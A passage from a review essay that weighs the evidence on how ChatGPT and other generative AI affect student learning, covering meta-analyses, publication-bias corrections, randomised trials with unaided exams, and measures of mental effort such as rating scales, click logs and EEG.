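Wang and Fan's mistakes are not unusual. Patrick O'Neill examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education for *Presumed Effective* (2026) and found serious problems in every one, as *LLAMA LIMA* reports. According to the details Williamson quotes in his article for the National Education Policy Center, none of the 14 had a coherent definition of what it was measuring or did enough to assess publication bias, and all had severe heterogeneity. O'Neill concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims.

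That is a very harsh verdict on all 14, and the complaint about coherence is partly a matter of judgement. O'Neill objects to treating "AI" or "ChatGPT" as a single intervention, so any meta-analysis that averages over different uses of ChatGPT is likely to fail. A reader who only wants to know whether the average is positive might accept such a mixture. But O'Neill also found that reviewers had misapplied and miscalculated their statistics, and that complaint doesn't depend on what counts as one intervention. The overly narrow intervals in some of the later meta-analyses, including Doo and Park's, are mistakes of this kind.

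Reviewers can also rely too much on a check for publication bias. In the preprint of *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education*, Boolzen and colleagues pooled 33 studies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and found an effect of 0.739 (0.325 to 1.15). Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggested bias, but a fail-safe test indicated that the result was robust. A fail-safe test calculates how many missing null results would make the pooled effect non-significant, and that number can be very large even when the effect is greatly exaggerated. *LLAMA LIMA* reports the same team's estimate, adjusted for publication bias, as 0.076.

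### Mathematics and programming

The best evidence against severe publication bias comes from *LLAMA LIMA*, which Anselm Strohmaier and colleagues update every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. RoBMA gave a Bayes factor of 0.36 for publication bias, meaning that the data were nearly three times as likely without bias as with it. On the usual scale that is only "anecdotal" evidence, and it leaves a 27% probability that bias is present. Correcting for bias lowered the effect only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.50.

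The 95% interval around the corrected effect runs from 0.00 to 0.72, even though the team considers the effect well supported. The lower end is zero because the RoBMA analysis puts about a 4% probability on the effect being exactly zero, and the interval leaves out only the lowest 2.5% of the probability. The lower limit of 0.000 in the estimate for AI in general may have the same cause.

The results for mathematics could differ from the rest because Strohmaier and colleagues were more selective. When a study had several comparison groups, they used the one whose activities were most similar to the AI group's. If a study's data looked implausible or its references did not exist, they each examined it separately, then wrote to the researchers. They excluded the study if nobody replied. For the November version, they dropped a study after learning that its data came, unacknowledged, from another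 group's paper. They also excluded one whose control group they had miscoded, an error that would probably have stayed in an ordinary journal article.

Even so, 0.50 is an unreliable estimate of what ChatGPT does for a mathematics student. The effect was 0.68 in the 27 of 37 studies where AI supplemented a teacher's lesson, but 0.09 in the four where it replaced the teacher, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.52. The 12 studies that randomised individual students found a smaller effect (0.35) than those that randomised whole classes (0.70), though the evidence that design matters was very weak. The studies also vary so much that the true effect in a new one could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.7.

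Programming studies don't show obvious publication bias either, but the effect there is small to begin with. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found nothing significant with Egger's test, which checks whether small studies have systematically different results (p = 0.585). The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies with unfavourable results are missing, gave zero. When one study at a time was left out, the pooled effect on learning stayed between 0.06 and 0.21. Tests for publication bias often miss it when there are few studies, but the uncorrected effect here is already close to the corrected figure for AI in general.

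| Evidence | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan's ChatGPT studies | 0.867 | 0.37 |
| Generative AI in science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.739 (preprint) | 0.076 |
| AI in general, from 67 meta-analyses | About 0.6 | 0.196 |
| Generative AI in mathematics | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The corrected effects are all positive, but they range from almost nothing to half a standard deviation. Some of that range must come from real differences between subjects and uses, and some probably comes from the corrections, which can't be accurate when the studies are small and varied. The usual figure of about 0.7 seems too high as an estimate of the average effect across subjects, but nobody yet knows by how much.

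### What would settle the size of the effect

Better corrections won't resolve this, because they all have to guess at unpublished results. The alternative is to keep results from going missing. In a preregistered trial, researchers put their hypothesis, outcome and sample size on a public register before collecting data. They then can't switch to a more favorable outcome unnoticed, and later reviewers can count the trials that were never published. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so statistical significance doesn't affect whether it is published. Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers called for high-quality preregistered experiments in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*.

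Those trials would have to be much bigger than the usual ones. A researcher who believes the published average of 0.7 will calculate that she needs about 32 students per group for an 80% chance of a significant result, but if the true effect is 0.2, she needs about 390. Estimating the effect to within 0.1 takes about 770 per group, and more if researchers assign whole classes instead of individual students, because classmates tend to resemble one another.

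One trial of that size would settle the effect for one kind of course, but the average across courses is much harder to estimate. If true effects vary as much between trials as they seem to in mathematics, where τ between studies is about 0.42, it would take nearly 70 trials to estimate the average to within 0.1, even if each trial were perfectly precise. A few large registered trials of one clearly defined use, such as feedback on first drafts in a first-year writing course, would be cheaper and more useful to a teacher.

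## What students can do when the AI is taken away

Even an exact average would be hard to interpret without knowing whether students had ChatGPT during the test, because a score earned with ChatGPT doesn't show how much of the work was the student's.

### How often students had ChatGPT on the test

Deng and colleagues' review included 48 comparisons that measured learning directly. Lawson and her colleagues found that in 7 of them, the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT on the final test. In Wang and Fan's retracted review, this happened in 8 of 36.

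In one of the seven, a translation study, the ChatGPT group translated the test passage with ChatGPT, while the others had to translate it without any technology. Lawson and her colleagues liken this kind of advantage to that of an open-book exam. The ChatGPT group would probably have done better even if nobody in it had learned anything about translation.

But the seven assisted tests that Lawson and her colleagues found are too few to explain all of Deng and colleagues' average effect of 0.712. If the 48 comparisons contributed equally to that average, and the seven assisted tests had a very large average effect of 1.5, the other 41 comparisons would still average about 0.58. All 27 significant results favoring ChatGPT also came from those 41.

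There may be more than seven. The team noticed the problem while discussing unclear cases and then created a code for it, so they could easily have missed it where researchers described their test in a sentence or two.

### Tests that researchers write themselves

A test taken without ChatGPT can still be a poor measure of learning. The 2025 commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examines the outcomes measured in two large sets of studies, one on chatbots and one on ChatGPT. Only 12% of the studies used standardised achievement tests, and 10% measured real-life outcomes such as course grades.

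One worry in the commentary is over-alignment, where the test closely matches what only one group practised. For example, a teacher might have one class practise complaint letters with ChatGPT for a month, then set all her students a complaint letter and mark it for tone and structure, which ChatGPT had been commenting on. The ChatGPT class may well write better complaint letters, but a general writing exam would probably show a much smaller difference.

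Standardised tests have the opposite weakness, because two weeks on one topic can hardly move a score that covers a whole year of mathematics. Small effects on these tests are therefore normal. Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials that used them, in a review cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. ChatGPT's 0.7 looks seven times as good as a typical educational programme, but much of the gap could come from the difference in tests.

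Course grades aren't a safe alternative either. They often include coursework that students can now do with ChatGPT, so they can reflect the AI's help.

### Programming exams with and without AI

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, by Sebastian Maier and colleagues, pooled 14 studies of how productively people program with AI and 10 of how much they learn. The effect on productivity, measured as finishing tasks faster or producing more code, was 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). The effect on learning, measured by exam scores after studying with or without AI, was 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47).

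The learning figure combines two kinds of exam with very different results.

| Exam | Studies | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or similar AI allowed | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| No AI allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

Whether students could use AI in the exam accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies. Maier and colleagues tried five other explanations, including the length of the course and the age of the students, and none accounted for any of it.

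This is what one would expect if AI helped students through the exam without teaching them much. But only three studies allowed AI in the exam, and Maier and colleagues rated two of them at high risk of bias and one at critical risk. Five of the eight effects from unaided exams were rated at lower risk. The comparison is therefore partly between weaker and stronger studies, and weaker studies tended to report larger effects. Whether the exam allowed AI explained much more of the variation than risk of bias did, so it is still the likelier explanation. The estimate of −0.06 also doesn't rule out some extra learning, since its interval includes a gain of 0.24.

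One experiment in the set shows the same gap within a single study. Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions and gave some of them Codex, an AI system that writes code. During training, the learners with Codex were 1.67 standard deviations ahead of the others. On an unaided test straight afterwards, they scored 61% and the others scored 63%.

### An experiment in a Turkish high school

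The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum.

Every session began with a teacher reviewing a topic, such as combinatorics, and solving an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems. At the end they took an exam with books and laptops closed, and each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, and independent graders marked them. Only the practice period differed between classes, which Bastani and colleagues had assigned to three conditions:

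- The control classes had their textbooks and notes, and no laptops.
- The "GPT Base" classes had a chat window much like ChatGPT's, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Its hidden instructions contained the current problem and asked it to act as a tutor.
- The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same chat window with longer instructions. These included the correct solution, common student mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. They also directed the model to give hints and hold back the answer.

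The school already assigned students to ordinary classes at random, so the three groups should have been alike at the start. Bastani and colleagues left out the honours classes, where assignment wasn't random. Scores in the table are out of 100, and each GPT group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect for that GPT group.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
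|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (about the same) |

The percentages look large partly because the scores were low. The 17% drop was 5.4 points, or 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to −0.04. So unrestricted GPT-4 probably did harm, though possibly very little.

The GPT Tutor result is in some ways more surprising. Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. The interval for the exam effect runs from about −0.11 to 0.08, so even a modest gain is unlikely. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and the textbook last, and would have misjudged what all three groups could do on their own an hour later.

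The students also misjudged how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse on the exam or learned less than the others. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. During practice, AI narrowed the spread of scores because weaker students gained the most from it, but on the exam the spread was no narrower than in the control classes.

Bastani and colleagues considered two reasons for the harm. GPT-4 could have taught students wrong methods, or students could have used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", so the team sent GPT Base that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems and found that it answered correctly only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done much worse on the exam problems that matched the practice problems it got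 wrong. They did at most slightly worse, so overreliance is the better explanation. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), who ran randomised trials with more than 1,200 people, describe a similar problem. They call current AI systems short-sighted collaborators because developers optimise them to give instant, complete answers, while a mentor would sometimes refuse.

The experiment involved only one school, which limits what it can show. The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students could do unaided that day, not whether the knowledge lasted. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them from students, so the experiment can't show which change prevented the harm.

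### An experiment in which ChatGPT helped

Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes of Middlebury College in the United States found the opposite. In their experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got a short introductory text and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, could also use AI, and about 70% of them used the ChatGPT account on their computer.

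Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. Students who had worked without AI got 56% right. Those who had worked with it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect size of 0.28, and part of the lead remained a week later. This comparison is fairer than most because both groups had the same time and reading, and the students without AI could use Google and Wikipedia before the test.

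Some students looked things up during the test, though, and more of them were in the AI group. The difference was 5.6 percentage points according to the supervisors and 9.6 points according to the students' later admissions. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Excluding those whom supervisors had caught lowered it only to 0.24. A good part of the gain therefore seems real, but cheating could easily produce an effect this large in a less closely supervised study.

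The essays show that how well students write with AI can differ greatly from how well they write without it. While students could use AI, graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher than those of the group without AI. Seven students had ChatGPT do the writing, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay with no help, and those seven lost their lead, scoring 0.14 standard deviations below the group without AI. With so few students, the second result is too imprecise to rule out that they wrote much worse or much better than that group.

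Students who had not used AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, far more than the actual gain of 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. But the Turkish students were too optimistic even after using AI, so experience with it doesn't reliably correct people's judgement of what they learned from it.

ChatGPT may have helped at Middlebury while GPT Base did harm in Turkey for several possible reasons. The Middlebury students were older, were reading about a new subject and most often asked ChatGPT to explain things. Contractor and Reyes also stress that they fixed study time, at 35 minutes, whereas students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to finish early. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the loss in exam scores from AI was concentrated among those who finished their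 homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored the same.

### Fourteen trials with unaided tests

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 14 earlier trials. They included only randomized trials of at least 50 students, excluding trials of workers or online volunteers. Each trial needed a comparison group without AI and a test on which nobody had AI. The published results also had to include enough statistics to calculate the effect in standard deviations and its margin of error.

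Where a trial had several AI groups or tests, the table gives each result.

| What students studied | Students | Effect on an unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, Turkey | 839 | −0.19 (GPT Base), −0.01 (GPT Tutor) |
| English, Nigeria | 759 | 0.24, and 0.21 on the school's own exam |
| Esperanto, Britain | 572 | 0.04, and −0.12 with advice on using AI |
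| Physics, China | 349 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Economics, Germany | 334 | 0.34, and 0.13 with AI only after ten minutes of reading |
| Java programming, Germany | 275 | −0.01 (ChatGPT), −0.07 (a purpose-built tutor) |
| Dental procedures, China | 187 | 0.67 |
| Python programming, Germany | 176 in two experiments | 0.25 and 0.42 |
| Orthopaedics, China | 110 | 0.40 |
| Construction engineering | 95 | 0.09, and 0.86 with a framework for prompts |
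| Children's heart disease, China | 77 | −0.07 |
| Radiation biology, Cyprus | 70 | 0.52 |
| Python programming, ages 10 to 17 | 69 | −0.05, and 0.41 a week later |

The average effect was 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is good evidence that ChatGPT can help people even after they stop using it. The effect is just over a quarter of the 0.712 that Deng and colleagues found, but the two sets of studies also differ in ways other than their tests.

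The largest gains that don't depend on special prompting come from training in medicine and dentistry. In Cyprus, second-year dental students did an assignment on radiation biology using either ChatGPT or an ordinary literature search. On an unannounced exam afterward, the ChatGPT group scored 0.52 higher. At Wuhan University in China, dental students spent a week learning operative skills from videos, and some of them also had ChatGPT. Those students scored 0.67 higher on a virtual-reality test of the skill, which a chatbot could hardly have done for them. But the other students had only the videos, so the gain may have come from having any help at all. In the fourth medical trial, on children's heart disease, both groups scored near the maximum, so the test could not have shown much difference.

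In the table, every effect of 0.40 or more comes from a trial with fewer than 200 students, and effects in the seven larger trials run from −0.19 to 0.34. Publication bias produces this pattern, though closer supervision in small trials could explain part of it. Contractor and Reyes didn't correct for publication bias or describe a systematic search for trials, and the true average for unaided tests may be lower than 0.19. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* gives a corrected estimate of 0.196 for AI in general, but it covers assisted tests and much older technology, so the similarity to 0.19 is probably a coincidence.

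Contractor and Reyes present their experiment only as a proof of concept that an ordinary chatbot can improve learning. They leave open whether widespread use of AI would raise or lower learning overall, because that depends partly on what students do with the time they save. The 14 trials fit that caution, since they show that students can learn more with AI but often don't.

### If the AI is always available

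Some readers will think it doesn't matter how students perform without AI, because they will have it for the rest of their lives, just as accountants no longer need to add up columns by hand. On this view, an exam without AI tests people in conditions they will rarely meet again, and the Turkish students' practice scores are a better guide to their future than their exam scores. Maier and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think banning AI from programming courses is neither realistic nor desirable, and they cite a survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to.

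Anyone who believes that students will always have ChatGPT should also object to the usual assisted test, in which only one group has AI. In the translation study, the students who learned without ChatGPT should have had it on the test as well. The experiment would then show whether studying with ChatGPT makes people better at working with it. It might not, because a student who has spent a term translating by hand can perhaps tell when the chatbot has translated a joke badly, and might produce the best translation. The seven assisted tests that Lawson and her colleagues found can't settle this, because they compared people who had the tool with people who didn't.

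Performance on an exercise may also poorly predict performance at work, even with the same tool. In Maier and colleagues' analysis, the effect of AI on programmers' productivity was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory effect was statistically significant. Programming tools have improved a lot since those studies, so the figures for real work are probably too low now. The results still show that gains on short, tidy tasks, like most course assignments, can be much smaller elsewhere.

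#### Checking the AI's mistakes

Bastani and colleagues answer the objection mainly by arguing that AI makes mistakes, and people who never learned the skill can't catch them. They add that these mistakes are hard to predict, since a model can do well on one task and fail on another that looks much the same.

In Bastani and colleagues' data, GPT Base almost always solved some practice problems correctly and almost always failed on others. Its users scored an estimated 36 points higher than the control classes on problems it never got wrong, and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Students who noticed a wrong answer and then worked alone should have done about as well as the control classes. The 9-point estimate is rough because it comes from extending a straight line to its end, but the students clearly weren't catching most of the errors.

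Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. But if a chatbot is right 99% of the time, people have less reason to look for its errors, and in harder work they need more knowledge to see them. Maier and colleagues point out that AI makes it more important in programming to judge and reason about code, and that students may fail to develop these abilities if AI does their exercises.

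The limited evidence from workplaces is consistent with this. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on an unaided test. They also cite Autor and colleagues, who found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. People who already know a field may be able to learn from an AI's work because they can judge it.

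Even experts can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers expected early-2025 AI tools to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually slowed them down by 19%. Better tools may well have reversed the slowdown since then.

#### Learning what comes next

People also need old knowledge to learn new things. Suppose ChatGPT wrote the loops for the student from the second week of the programming course. In the fifth week she has to learn how to sort a list, which takes one loop inside another. A classmate who understands loops can treat the inner one as a single item and think about the sorting. The student who relied on ChatGPT has to work out the loops and the sorting at once, and even a clear explanation from ChatGPT has to fit into the same small working memory.

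A student who wants to become a programmer still has reason to learn to write a sorting program, even though ChatGPT can write one, because at some point she will have to decide what a program should do and whether it does it. A biologist can reasonably skip the course and let ChatGPT write the program.

This is the most plausible answer to the objection, but it has the least evidence behind it. The 14 trials tested students on the material they had been studying or on the course it belonged to. Contractor and Reyes collected no results on how easily students learned the next topic.

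#### What the AI can't do

ChatGPT can't do some tasks, such as drilling a tooth, and it isn't much use to a nurse who has ten seconds to notice that a dose is wrong. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

This argument gets weaker every year as a general case for unaided exams, because AI keeps getting better at desk work and is available in more places. Anyone who justified a writing or programming course in 2023 by listing what ChatGPT couldn't write would have to replace most of the list now. The argument remains strong for surgery, flying and other work done by hand or under time pressure.

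The objection is therefore most convincing for tasks like formatting references, where the result is easy to check and nobody needs the skill for anything else. Most of what schools teach does not meet both conditions.

### Testing everyone both ways

An experiment could settle much of this disagreement by randomly assigning students to learn a unit with or without AI, then giving them all two exams, one without AI and one on which everyone had the same chatbot. Supervisors would have to watch the exam without AI closely, given what happened at Middlebury.

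If students who learned with AI do worse on their own but as well as the others when everyone has the chatbot, the objector is right about that skill, at least while the chatbot is available. If students who learned without AI do better both with and without the chatbot, assisted performance can't be used to defend learning with AI. If students who learned with AI do better in both conditions, the only open question for that unit is whether the advantage lasts.

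Two additions to the experiments would address most of the remaining arguments. Researchers could include some problems on the assisted exam that they know the chatbot gets wrong, and count how many students notice. They could also teach everyone the next unit in the same way and see who learns it faster. This second test would give the first direct evidence on whether relying on AI for one topic makes the next one harder to learn.

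The experiment would need roughly 430 students in each group if the true effect on unaided tests is about 0.19. Only the Sierra Leone trial had that many, and it randomised 48 whole classrooms, which made its result less precise. But trials on this scale are possible. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school students to practise mathematics on a learning platform with or without AI support, and tested them a week later on material they had practised and material they hadn't. Adding a second exam, with AI for everyone, would have taken about one more lesson.

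## What lower mental effort means

Students who study with ChatGPT report less mental effort, and in some experiments they also do worse once they can no longer use it. They may have learned less because they thought less. But the pooled drop in effort that Deng and colleagues found also fits a more favourable explanation from cognitive load theory, in which students lost only the effort that was getting in their way. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what their measures of effort reflect.

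### One number from 1 to 9

The simplest measure is a question that the educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992. After a task, students rate how much mental effort they invested, from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). Many researchers add a second nine-point question about how difficult the task was. Answering takes seconds, so researchers can ask after every exercise.

The rating is a single total, so it doesn't show why effort was low. Suppose three students calculate the standard deviation of ten numbers and all rate their effort at 2. The first has an easier task because a worksheet fills in most of the steps. The second has done fifty such calculations and hardly needs to think. The third pastes the numbers into ChatGPT and doesn't engage with the problem. Only the second student is sure to manage the next calculation alone.

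High ratings of mental effort are also ambiguous. One student might rate her effort at 7 because her spreadsheet kept turning the numbers into dates, and another because he was working out why the formula divides by nine instead of ten. If ChatGPT brings both ratings down to 4, she has lost nothing, but he may not have learned what the lesson was meant to teach. Both ratings fall by three points, so the class average doesn't show this difference.

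Students also rate tasks that take little thought as effortful. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, a September 2026 experiment by Christian Bergh and colleagues, computing students spent five minutes copying out sample code before they wrote any programs, and 49% of them rated the copying at least as effortful as the first programming task.

### Questionnaires that separate kinds of load

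Longer questionnaires try to measure intrinsic, extraneous and germane load separately. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), one of the earliest experiments on ChatGPT and mental effort, used a questionnaire of this kind with seven statements, which students rated from 1 to 7.

In spring 2023, 91 students at a German university had 20 minutes to help a fictitious friend decide whether sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles was safe. Stadler and colleagues randomly assigned 44 of them to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 47 to Google. The students filled in the questionnaire and then wrote the friend a recommendation without notes. Two raters counted how many of seven relevant points each recommendation mentioned, such as the risk of inhaling particles from a spray.

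| Measure | Google | ChatGPT | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic load (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 3.16 | 0.83 |
| Extraneous load (1 to 7) | 3.96 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Germane load (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 3.14 | 1.21 |
| Relevant points mentioned (0 to 7) | 1.87 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The ChatGPT group reported less of every kind of load, with the biggest drop in the kind that is supposed to build knowledge, and gave Paul fewer reasons. Yan and colleagues' argument predicts both results. But Stadler and colleagues didn't examine the students' searches or chats, so the ChatGPT group may have given fewer reasons because they read about fewer of the seven points, rather than because they thought less.

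A much larger follow-up suggests that content isn't the whole explanation. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Its results support the theory that people risk learning a topic more shallowly from a chatbot's summary than from web links, even when the core facts are the same. The proposed reason is that people who follow links have to find and combine the sources on their own.

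It is less clear that the questionnaire separated the kinds of load. One sample statement for germane load is that it was "difficult to connect the central content". Someone who disagrees may not have tried to connect anything, or may have found the connections easy because ChatGPT had spelled them out. Scores on the three scales were also correlated with each other, at between 0.43 and 0.56. Students who reported more extraneous load even tended to give slightly better recommendations (a correlation of 0.25), although this kind of load is supposed to get in the way. These correlations arise partly because the Google group scored higher on everything, but the scales may also mostly reflect one general sense of how demanding the task felt.

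Other researchers deliberately combine mental effort with other aspects of thinking in a single score. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned people to write an argument with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored lower on a scale covering mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. A lower total could mean that people thought less deeply, or only that they put in less effort.

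### Time and clicks

Researchers who distrust self-reports can measure how long students work, which is easy to record. According to *PAUSE* (2026), study time on the problems most open to AI help fell sharply on one adaptive tutoring platform after ChatGPT's release. But time doesn't measure how hard students think. Stadler and colleagues' students reported very different mental loads even though they all worked for 20 minutes.

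Students can also spend the same total time on a task but use it differently. In the Middlebury experiment, both groups spent the same time on average, but Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of it on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. Students with AI also enjoyed the task 11% more.

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) recorded behaviour in more detail. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, soon after Stadler and colleagues' study. Over two hours, 117 university students read three texts in English, their second language, and wrote an essay about education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise, during which one group had GPT-4 (instructed to give advice but not write the essay), one could chat with a human writing expert, one had software that checked their writing, and one had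 no help.

The GPT-4 group's essays improved by about 2 points more than those of each other group, including the group with the expert. Some students achieved this by pasting in sentences that the chatbot had offered as examples. The groups did not differ significantly on a ten-question test of what they had read or on another test about a new topic. These test results are weaker evidence against ChatGPT than they seem, because every student had read the material for two hours before getting any help, which left one hour for differences to appear.

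Fan and colleagues use "metacognitive laziness" for students' tendency to hand the planning and checking of their work to AI. Students with GPT-4 didn't report less effort than students without help, rating it 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.79. The evidence for laziness comes from logs of clicks, keystrokes and page views. During revision, the GPT-4 group kept switching between the chatbot and their essay, while students without help more often moved between their essay, the readings and the instructions.

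The software logged every exchange with the chatbot as "other", so a student who asked GPT-4 whether her paragraph met the marking criteria, and argued with its reply, would not have counted as evaluating her work. The GPT-4 group opened the instructions and the criteria more often than the students without help, which does not seem lazy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no mature measure of metacognitive laziness and describe it only as something AI may trigger. Yan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about frequent use of generative AI, but its students used GPT-4 for one hour.

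### Giving up

People can also show low effort by giving up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people whom they recruited online. (These are the short arithmetic and reading experiments in Riva and colleagues' review.)

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. Some of them had a GPT-5 assistant whose instructions contained the solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then, without warning, they lost the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither wrong answers nor skips affected their pay, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try.

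| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pre-test | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and solving three was much easier with GPT-5. They lost 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a pre-test without AI and lost about 12% of each group. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.239).

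Skipping also depends on ability, although Liu and colleagues call it a measure of persistence independent of ability. A person who can't subtract fractions has more reason to skip than one who can. During practice, people with GPT-5 skipped less than the others, which reflects how easily they could get answers more than how determined they were.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same on the pre-test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those less interested in fractions may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems.

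Liu and colleagues provide evidence about effort after AI help has ended, while most other studies measure effort during it. They suggest that a person who has just watched an AI solve problems in seconds may come to expect that pace, so two minutes of ordinary work feels unreasonably long. If so, a student's effort ratings are hard to compare over time, because after a month of using ChatGPT she might rate the same homework as more effortful than before. But their experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and they tested people right after the help ended, so the effect may wear off within the hour.

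### Recording the brain

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The team then estimated connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes are statistically related.

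Brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, but their connectivity was still reduced in two frequency bands. The researchers call this lingering effect "cognitive debt".

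The study got a lot of attention, but Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a design like this needs about 159 people. They also note that the team ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on pairs of electrodes without making clear how it corrected for the number of tests. A thousand uncorrected tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 significant results even if the tools made no difference.

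They also question how the study's results were interpreted. The team counted a connection only if it was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer counted connections doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. By that count, ChatGPT users had more connections than people without tools in one frequency band. People who used a search engine quoted their essays as well as people with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that cognitive debt grows with the amount of help. The fourth session also reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity may explain some of its results.

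Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity can reflect shifts of attention, a different strategy or lower motivation. A larger study would not by itself rule out these explanations. Editing a chatbot's essay is a different task from writing one, so brain activity would probably differ. An EEG can show that difference, but not whether the editor would have learned anything from the missing activity.

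### Measuring several things at once

The September 2026 programming experiment is the most useful of these studies for comparing measures, because Bergh and colleagues collected nearly all of them from the same people. They analysed data from 55 undergraduates, nearly all with at most a year's experience of the C programming language. Each student had 30 minutes to do three exercises of increasing difficulty, using either ChatGPT or Google (without its AI features). The students then answered ten open questions about the exercises and their code, without being able to see the code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

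| Measure | ChatGPT (29 students) | Google (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Questions without help, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Questions without help, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Time on the exercises | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Effort on the first exercise (1 to 9) | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Effort on the third exercise (1 to 9) | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |

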